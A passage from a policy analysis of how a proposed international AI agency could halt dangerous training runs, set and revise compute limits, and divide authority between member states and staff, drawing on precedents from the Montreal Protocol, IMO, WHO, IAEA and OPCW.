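Most alarms could be false even with good monitoring, because dangerous runs are presumably rare. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 runs are dangerous, and that monitoring flags nine of those ten and 5% of the safe ones. If the agency halted every flagged run, it would halt nearly 60, about 50 of them safe. At $2 per chip per hour, halting a 100,000-chip cluster for a week would cost $34 million, so 50 such needless halts would cost $1.7 billion.

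MIRI's researchers, who think that failing to stop one dangerous training run could kill everyone, would consider an unnecessary halt a small loss. A government that considers the danger remote would see it as a heavy burden on its leading companies. WHO has faced criticism both for overreacting and for acting too late. Critics accused it of exaggerating the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which proved milder than many had feared, and then of waiting more than four months to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014.

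### Safeguards for a fast halt

Drafters could make a halt easy to start but hard to prolong. For example, the staff might halt a run for 72 hours on their own authority, long enough for inspectors to examine it. Eight of 15 council members could extend the halt to 30 days, and any further extension would need ten votes. At about $2 per chip-hour, a mistaken 72-hour halt of 100,000 chips would cost about $14 million.

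Under this arrangement, the halt could expire on day 30 while the run is still dangerous. Six members could let the run resume by refusing to vote for an extension, and a power with a veto could wait for the halt to expire. The agency could reduce this problem by excluding the accused state from votes on renewal, as both inspection treaties do for votes on inspections. It could also require the developer to answer the inspectors' main concerns before restarting.

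Independent experts could review each halt afterwards and publish their findings. If the director-general had halted several runs on poor evidence, the council could suspend the emergency power. States also need some deterrent against making false accusations. According to the test ban treaty text published by the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, a state that abuses its right to request inspections can lose that right for a period or lose its eligibility for the organisation's council.

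Compensation would make halts easier for developers to accept, but the agency might not be able to afford it. Paying for a mistaken one-week halt at a cluster of 100,000 chips would use more than a third of the annual budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Worse, an agency short of money might hesitate to halt a run it had good reason to fear. Developers could pay into a shared insurance fund instead. With the numbers above, the premium would be about $1.7 million per run.

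### Who would switch off the chips?

The host government would have to order the company to stop, because neither draft gives the agency police or soldiers. If the company refused, the government could send officers to the site or have the power cut. Inspectors at declared data centres could then confirm that the chips were idle. The earlier draft also requires operators to power down AI hardware whenever the agency can't verify its use, so a company couldn't keep running by shutting the inspectors out.

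If the host government refused, other states would have to act. They could stop supplying chips or impose sanctions, but neither would end a training run due to finish the next day. Article XII of both drafts therefore allows any member to take "protective actions" against a project that is building superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. A member that acts must publicly explain why and stop once the danger is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

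In an emergency, the drafts let a state attack without a prior vote. The council reviews the attack only afterwards, and under the November draft, an attacker could block a finding against itself if it was the United States or China. Military action is therefore the most violent measure in the drafts but has one of the weakest checks. Scher and colleagues call it a last resort needed for deterrence. The threat would be credible against a small country, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war.

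A technical alternative would be to build chips that stop by default. Scher and colleagues suggest putting locks in new chips, which would then need regular approval from several countries to keep working. They propose this to discourage states from leaving the treaty, but in an emergency a country could also halt a cluster by withholding the next approval. If each approval lasted 24 hours, a halt would take a day at most. Older chips wouldn't have the locks, though, and the United States or China could use the locks to shut down the other's data centres during a trade dispute.

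## Can a state be bound by a decision it voted against?

A treaty normally creates duties only for the states that consent to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies the same principle to amendments, so a state that never accepts an amendment usually keeps its old obligations. If an AI agency cut the training limit against China's vote, China would be bound by the new limit only if it had already agreed to let other states change it.

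States often give this kind of consent in advance. When a government ratifies a treaty, it can accept that a later vote may change certain parts, usually technical ones. Forethought traces majority voting to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. States gave up their vetoes in these unions because the unions had little authority and technical experts accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did.

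Without advance consent, a treaty can quickly go out of date. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted amendments to its 1960 safety convention six times between 1966 and 1973. Each amendment needed formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties to take effect, and none received it, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

Drafters of an AI treaty could copy any of four existing procedures. The table starts with the one that binds an outvoted state most firmly.

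| Procedure | Votes needed to adopt a change | What can still stop it for everyone | What an outvoted state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | two thirds, with a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | nothing | comply or leave |
| IMO tacit acceptance | usually two thirds | objections from about a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's shipping tonnage | object, and stay outside that change |
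| WHO health regulations | simple majority | nothing | reject the change by a deadline |
| Aviation standards | two thirds of ICAO's Council | disapproval by a majority of member states | notify a difference |

### Faster cuts under the Montreal Protocol

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows the parties to "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can vote under the same kind of double majority that the Multilateral Fund uses. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

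Adjustments greatly sped up the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The 1987 text only required developed countries to halve their consumption by 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The 1990 decision took effect in a little over eight months, as *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records. By comparison, the United States took six years to ratify a 2016 amendment that added a new group of chemicals.

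The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no state has had to obey a cut it voted against under the Protocol. Chemical companies were also finding substitutes for CFCs, which made faster cuts easier to accept. The record is good evidence that advance consent saves time, but it provides little evidence about whether a great power would comply after losing a vote.

National law can also prevent a decision from being enforced. In 2006 a US appeals court held that a later decision by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide was not law that American courts could enforce. Adjustments to the phase-out dates avoid this problem because the Clean Air Act requires the US government to speed up its phase-out when the parties speed up theirs. An AI treaty would need a similar American law, which Congress could later repeal.

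### Silence as consent at the IMO

After its old procedure failed, the IMO began to treat silence as consent, which is called tacit acceptance. Under its 1974 safety convention, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

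An amendment doesn't bind the states that objected to it, even if too few objected to stop it. But their ships may have to comply anyway. Parties to MARPOL, the IMO's pollution convention, must not treat the ships of non-parties more favourably than other ships, so an objector's tanker would probably have to meet the new standard when it called at Rotterdam.

In 2025 the IMO tried to use tacit acceptance for something much bigger than a technical update. Its Net-Zero Framework would set an emissions standard for ships' fuel and charge ships that missed it. The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend. In October the committee met again to vote on adopting the framework as an amendment to MARPOL. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the parties voting.

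MARPOL lets the committee require explicit acceptance for a particular amendment, and the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed this for the framework, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Leaving aside the tonnage test, 36 of the 108 parties to the relevant part of MARPOL would have had to object to stop the framework under tacit acceptance, while 72 would have had to accept it under the American and Saudi proposal. The proposal would therefore have made a government's silence count against the framework instead of for it.

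The committee never voted on that proposal. The shipowners' association BIMCO reports in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that a vote was near when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. It would have failed if four states had switched from yes to no. China, India, Japan and South Korea had all supported the framework in April. In October, China and India voted to adjourn, and Japan and South Korea abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*. Before the meeting, the US government had threatened the framework's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials.

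The framework was largely unchanged after a round of talks in September 2026, as Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. By November, several delegations were arguing that MARPOL's rules on air pollution could not include compulsory payments. The IMO then gave the day it had reserved for the adoption vote to ordinary committee business, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

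On 4 December 2026 the committee ended its session with only an outline for a new text. States will negotiate the text in April 2027. Most parties, by now including China, still backed the framework, but the outline is weaker than the framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). For example, a company whose ships missed the standard could invest in cleaner shipping and earn a return instead of paying into a fund for developing countries. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision would have made it harder to agree later on guidelines and verification.

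The United States could have let the others adopt the framework and then exempted itself by objecting. Instead it fought adoption, presumably because its ships would still have faced the charge in foreign ports. Tacit acceptance removes an obstacle after adoption, but it gives opponents more reason to prevent adoption. An AI power would also fight adoption if it expected other countries to refuse models trained above a limit it had rejected.

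### Opting out of health and aviation rules

The WHO's International Health Regulations cover how states detect and report outbreaks. Changes to the regulations bind every state that doesn't reject them or register a reservation by a deadline. The WHO's separate Pandemic Agreement will bind only states that ratify it (South Centre, 2025).

WHO members adopted amendments to the regulations by consensus in 2024, including a new category of "pandemic emergency", according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline for most states. In a statement published by its health department, HHS, the government objected to vague terms and to WHO influence over domestic policy. A few other countries also rejected the amendments, which took effect for most other states that September.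 The United States had joined the consensus under its previous government, but this didn't prevent the new one from rejecting the amendments.

Aviation rules are even looser. Under the 1944 *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, two thirds of the ICAO Council can adopt a standard, which takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. Article 38 then lets a state that finds a standard impracticable notify ICAO of how its own practice differs. The state has 60 days to do this when a standard is amended.

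If a state notifies a difference that puts its requirements below the international minimum, other countries need not recognise its certificates for aircraft or pilots. Airlines therefore have a strong reason to want their government to comply. The convention allows no differences over the high seas, where aircraft from many countries share airspace that belongs to no country.

### Leaving after a defeat

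An outvoted state that can't opt out can still withdraw. Amendments to the IMO's founding treaty bind all members one year after two thirds have accepted them. A member can give notice in the first 60 days of that year and leave on the day the amendment takes effect, under a clause reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Leaving the Montreal Protocol takes a year, so a party that gave notice on the day it lost a vote could have to obey the new limit for several months before it left.

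The International Whaling Commission's 1982 ban on commercial whaling bound only the whaling countries that did not keep an objection to it. Norway objected in time and has hunted whales commercially for decades without leaving the commission. Japan, which had not kept its objection, left in June 2019, nine months after members voted 41 to 27 against its proposal to resume commercial whaling. It started commercial whaling again the next day.

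The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, though it had not lost a vote. Rubio and Kennedy (2026), in *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization*, blamed the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and accused it of acting against American interests. According to HHS, the 2024 amendments to the WHO's health rules would have bound the United States even after it withdrew, so it had to reject them separately.

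### When one exemption defeats the purpose

An opt-out does limited damage if each state's compliance helps on its own. If a country that uses 5% of the world's CFCs refuses a ban, the ban still covers the other 95%. Much of an AI agency's work would be similar. A report of a dangerous incident in Japan is useful even if India doesn't report its own incidents, and a laboratory that protects its models from theft makes everyone a little safer.

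A training limit is different because a single run could do the damage, and few countries could host such a run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a dangerous run over a year is 30% in the United States, 10% in China and 1% in each of eight other countries, and that a limit reduces that chance to zero wherever it applies. With no limit, the chance of at least one dangerous run is 42%. With a limit, the chance is 1% if only one of the eight opts out and 30% if only the United States does.

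Even the 30% figure depends on everyone else still complying. If members cut the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and the United States rejected the cut, American companies could keep training at the old limit, using ten times as much compute per run as Chinese companies. China would then probably reject the cut too.

A government can reject a change just before the deadline, as the United States did in 2025, and leave its rivals little or no time to respond. The whaling convention addresses this by giving other members extra time to object after the first objection. An AI treaty could copy that rule, but it would do more for fairness to China than for safety, because both China and the United States might end up outside the new limit.

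The best argument for allowing opt-outs even here is that a state denied one may withdraw from the treaty. If the United States opted out of a cut, it would still have to observe the old limit and admit inspectors, but if it withdrew, both obligations would eventually end. An opt-out is therefore a reasonable concession if the old limit is still low enough to be safe. If better algorithms have already made that limit dangerous, keeping the United States in the treaty would mainly help other states monitor the danger.

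### Should objections count by compute?

The IMO's tonnage test stops a large group of small states from imposing rules on most of the world's ships. Under a similar test for AI, states with half of the world's compute could block a new limit by objecting. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States could block any change alone, while China could only exempt itself. If 65 of the 193 members objected, they could also block a change under the test that counts states, even if none of them had data centres.

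The Montreal Protocol used a test of this type and later dropped it. Under the original 1987 rule, the states supporting an adjustment had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The parties replaced this rule with separate majorities of developing and other countries (UNEP, *The London Amendment (1990)*). No country used half of the world's CFCs, and none registers half of the world's shipping, so neither test gave one state the control that a compute test would give the United States.

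Another weakness of tonnage is that it counts for the country where a ship is registered, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have more than 40% of the total even though foreigners own most of those ships. Compute counted by location would have the same weakness. A double majority with several leading states in one chamber would at least avoid a veto by a single state.

### Matching the decision to the procedure

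An agency could use all of these procedures, with firmer ones where an exemption would do more harm.

| AI decision | Suitable procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting forms and methods of counting chips | Notified differences | Other states can convert the figures if they know how a country's method differs |
| Incident reporting and protection of models from theft | Opt-out by a deadline | Each state that complies reduces some of the risk |
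| Size at which chip clusters need monitoring | Tacit acceptance, without exemptions for single objectors | It needs frequent updates, and an exempt state could hide a large run |
| Training limit, within a range fixed in the treaty | Binding adjustment | One exempt AI power could defeat the purpose |
| New kinds of restriction, such as limits on research | Amendment that states must ratify | Members never agreed to them in advance |

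A fixed range would make advance consent less risky, because each government would know before joining the worst result of losing a vote. For example, a treaty could let members vote to lower the limit from 10^26 to as low as 10^25 operations, and require an amendment to go further. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, cuts within that range could keep pace for a little over three years. A range down to 10^24 would last twice as long, but governments would have to accept a much larger possible loss.

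The agency would also need shorter deadlines than the older treaties. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol normally takes at least a year from first proposal to taking effect. Members could instead adopt a schedule of cuts several years ahead, as the protocol's parties did, and use later votes only to speed it up or slow it down.

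## Which decisions should go to the agency's staff?

States can lose control of an agency without being outvoted if they let its permanent staff settle some questions or choose which proposals come to a vote. A treaty's voting rules therefore only partly determine who would control an AI agency.

### Pooling and delegation

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes pooling, in which states make joint decisions that no single state can block, from delegation, in which they grant authority to an independent body. A state can be outvoted if it pools authority, and if it delegates authority, the body's staff may pursue their own aims.

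Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organisations on delegation and pooling, using the formal rules in force in 2010. The delegation score depends on whether the secretariat can take the initiative in nine areas, such as proposing policies, drafting the budget or suspending a member. The pooling score covers six kinds of decision, including policy, the budget and treaty amendments. A decision scores highest if a simple majority can take it, it binds every member, and no state has to ratify it afterwards.

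The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The International Maritime Organization was in the top tenth for pooling, but its staff of 300 mostly provided secretarial support. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, had staff who drafted laws and could take governments to court, but its members decided by consensus, which gave each government a veto.

Organisations with more members tended to have more delegation and more pooling. Delegation was also higher in organisations that covered many policy areas, and lower where one member was far more powerful than the average. An AI agency would have a large membership but a narrow subject and two dominant members, so the prediction for delegation is unclear. The model explains only about a quarter of the variation in delegation, compared with about two thirds for pooling. The delegation scores mostly measure the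 power to make proposals, so they are a poor guide to how much freedom inspectors have.

### Why states delegate, and how they keep control

Economists use principal-agent theory to study cases where one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the work and may want something different. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues apply the theory to international bodies in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*. The member states are the principals, and they can control the staff to varying degrees.

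An AI agency's staff could act while delegates were still waiting for instructions from their capitals, and could include engineers, which most foreign ministries lack. The staff might also be more credible than any government. China would have little reason to believe an American count of Chinese chips, but it might accept one from an international team.

The agency's staff might exaggerate a danger to protect their budget, or overlook a violation to stay on good terms with the government that lets them in. Companies could influence inspectors who hope to work for them later. States can limit these risks by choosing the head of the staff, setting the budget, requiring reports and keeping the right to dismiss the head. But if states control the staff too tightly, the staff will no longer seem neutral, and neutrality is one of the main reasons to delegate decisions to them.

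Even staff who can only make proposals may have a lot of influence. Suppose the training limit is 10^26 operations and a council decides by simple majority. The council's middle member wants 10^25, the staff want 10^24, and each member prefers whichever limit is fewer factors of ten from their own choice. If only the staff can propose a change and members can't amend it, the staff can get a limit just above 10^24 passed, because the middle member would slightly prefer that to 10^26. If members could amend the proposal, they would settle on 10^25.

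### Who reports and who judges at the IAEA

At the IAEA, the staff establish the facts and the Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its obligations. On 1 September 2026, the staff reported that they could not verify the status of nuclear sites that Iran had closed to them. Eight days later, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Iran complained that this risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association.

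The staff's own work also involves political judgement. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, notes that IAEA members have never tried to agree on a definition of non-compliance. In 2003 the United States pressed the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to use the term about Iran, because it expected this to send the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran and preferred to wait. The IAEA's lawyers advised ElBaradei that he could choose whether and when to use the term. His November report referred to "breaches" instead. The Board copied his language and didn't find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. The European governments already wanted a delay, but ElBaradei, who had no vote, made it easier for them to get one.

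A Director General can also try to resolve a problem with the state concerned before the Board considers it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the Board's rules require him to raise urgent matters but otherwise leave him largely free to decide what to report. An AI treaty could narrow this discretion by requiring the staff to report every unexplained gap of more than, say, 1,000 chips. The staff would still have to explain what the gap probably meant, because few governments could work that out from raw data.

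### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its members reappointed him by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended. By early 2002 the United States wanted him to leave. It accused him of mismanaging money and of seeking inappropriate roles for the organisation, such as helping with weapons inspections in Iraq, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002). Bustani blamed underfunding for the financial problems and said that people in Washington wanted "somebody more obedient". British diplomats and other large contributors had also complained about his cuts to inspections in February 2001 (Hansard, 2002).

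The United States first asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation, then asked the conference of all members to dismiss him.

| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, March | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28, two thirds of all 41 members | failed |
| Conference, 22 April | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37, two thirds of those voting yes or no | passed |

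Both results depended on how each body counted abstentions. The March motion would have passed under the conference's rule, because 17 is more than two thirds of 22. The April motion would have failed under the Council's rule, because it would have needed 97 votes, two thirds of the 145 parties that the convention then had according to an American statement published by the Acronym Institute (2002).

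The United States had one vote and no veto, but it paid 22% of the budget. An official of the organisation told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. This raised fears that the organisation would collapse, according to the Sun Journal. Some states may have voted for his removal to save the organisation's funding, and others because they shared the American complaints. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists Brazil, China and Russia among the seven states that voted against removing him, and France among those that abstained.

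Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears staff disputes from other international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003, the judges found that the conference had felt bound to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States, for "extremely vague" reasons. They set the decision aside and awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005 and €50,000 in damages. They reasoned that if members could dismiss a director-general whenever they liked, officials would be open to political pressure. They added that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

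The organisation paid Bustani damages, but he had not asked for his job back and his successor had already been in office for a year, so the United States kept the change of leadership it had wanted.

The chemical weapons treaty had no specific rule for removing its director-general. An AI treaty could limit dismissal to serious misconduct and require an independent hearing, followed by a two-thirds vote of all members. These rules would not stop a large contributor from withholding money, but if members paid a year's contributions in advance, the agency would at least have time to find other funds.

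### The technical body in MIRI's draft

The Coalition Technical Body in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues proposes changes to technical rules and also makes some decisions itself. Its staff keep a list of approved training methods, and any transfer of AI chips needs their approval. They can also reject a training run if they don't get enough access to its data. A division that includes a representative of every member state decides which AI research to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

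The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, choose the director-general and can agree to recall him or her. Either country can veto any decision of the technical body.

The staff's freedom depends heavily on how many states it takes to overrule them. The table assumes that each state independently objects to 20% of staff decisions.

| Who can overrule the staff | Staff decisions that stand |
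|---|---|
| Any one of 15 council members | 4% |
| Either the United States or China, as in MIRI's draft | 64% |
| The United States and China together | 96% |
| Any 8 of 15 council members | 99.6% |

The staff would also have little chance to exploit information that the United States and China lack, because the technical body must give both governments all the information it receives. Other members have no right to this information, so they would find it harder to tell whether the staff were doing their job. Because only Council members pay for the regular budget, the United States or China could do far more damage by withholding money than the United States could in 2002.

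### Which AI decisions suit the staff?

An AI treaty could divide the work roughly as follows.

| Decision | Role of the staff | Role of the states |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and operations | decide | approve the method in advance |
| Routine inspections of declared sites | decide when and where | set the budget and the rules on access |
| Training limits and technical definitions | propose changes, and make small ones | set the permitted range and overrule changes |
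| Finding a state in breach | publish the evidence and a conclusion | vote, without the accused state |
| Penalties | advise | vote and carry them out |

Routine inspections shouldn't need a vote, because every member accepts them when it joins, and a vote would give governments a chance to protect their allies. Governments should decide on penalties, though, because the agency's staff have no chips to withhold and no trade to cut off, so a penalty only works if governments are willing to impose it.

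Findings of breach are the hardest decisions to assign to either the staff or governments. Inspectors can establish that 10,000 of a country's declared chips are missing, but they may need intelligence from other countries to learn whether its government hid them. A finding could also lead to sanctions or even an attack, and governments will want to control that risk. But they may vote to protect their allies whatever the evidence. If the staff had to publish a conclusion first, a government that voted against it would at least have to explain why.

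### Are technical limits really technical?

Critics can object that a training limit is a political decision because it determines who may compete. MIRI's draft, for example, sets a limit of 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained above it by mid-2025. Owners could keep using these models, with limits on further training, but a newcomer in Brazil could not legally train an equivalent with the same amount of compute.

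Even the definition of an operation can favour some developers. Many developers save computing power by training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If the agency counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, they could perform twice as many operations within the limit. MIRI's draft removes that advantage by counting each 8-bit operation in full.

One reply is that a limit affects competition whoever sets it, so a council vote wouldn't make the choice less political. Governments might also trade their votes on the limit for favours elsewhere. States could instead make the political choice once, by agreeing on which dangers the limit should prevent and how far it may move, and leave the staff to apply it. For example, the treaty could require them to lower the limit if models trained just below it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. MIRI's draft already lets the technical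 body test models for a similar purpose.

This reply works well for small adjustments, but someone still has to choose the tests, and a test can be harder for one company's models to pass than for another's. The council should therefore approve the tests before anyone knows which models will fail them. The states should still decide on any cut large enough to put a company out of business.

### Who gets the jobs?

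Rules on hiring can also shift power between states. The IAEA Statute makes competence the main criterion for hiring staff, but it also requires "due regard" for members' contributions and for wide geographical recruitment. If an AI agency had 500 posts and divided them in proportion to each state's assessed share of the UN budget, about 110 would go to Americans and 100 to Chinese citizens.

Hiring for expertise could favour the two countries even more. Six leading developers named 2,708 contributors in their publications, according to figures from Scher and colleagues. About 80% had worked on models from American companies and 20% on models from Chinese ones. Many of these people are presumably citizens of other countries, but an agency that wanted experts without ties to either country's AI industry would probably have to train its own.

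The IAEA's members promise not to influence its staff, but an official who expects to return to a government job may still be reluctant to offend that government. An AI agency could reduce this risk by using mixed teams and keeping inspectors away from sites owned by their former employers.

States care about who fills the senior posts below director-general, too. An American official told Brugger that Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy was "the straw that broke the camel's back". The United States and China might agree to share the senior posts in an AI agency, for example with an American director-general and a Chinese chief inspector. That could make both governments more willing to join, but each official might act mainly for their own country.

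The rule for choosing the director-general affects all of these appointments. If the votes of eight of the 15 council members were enough, America's allies might install someone China distrusted, and that person would then hire the inspectors. A two-thirds rule like the IAEA's would require a candidate with wider support. MIRI's draft allows the director-general a second four-year term if the United States and China both agree, so a director-general who wanted one would have to avoid angering either country. A single term of six or seven years would remove that pressure.
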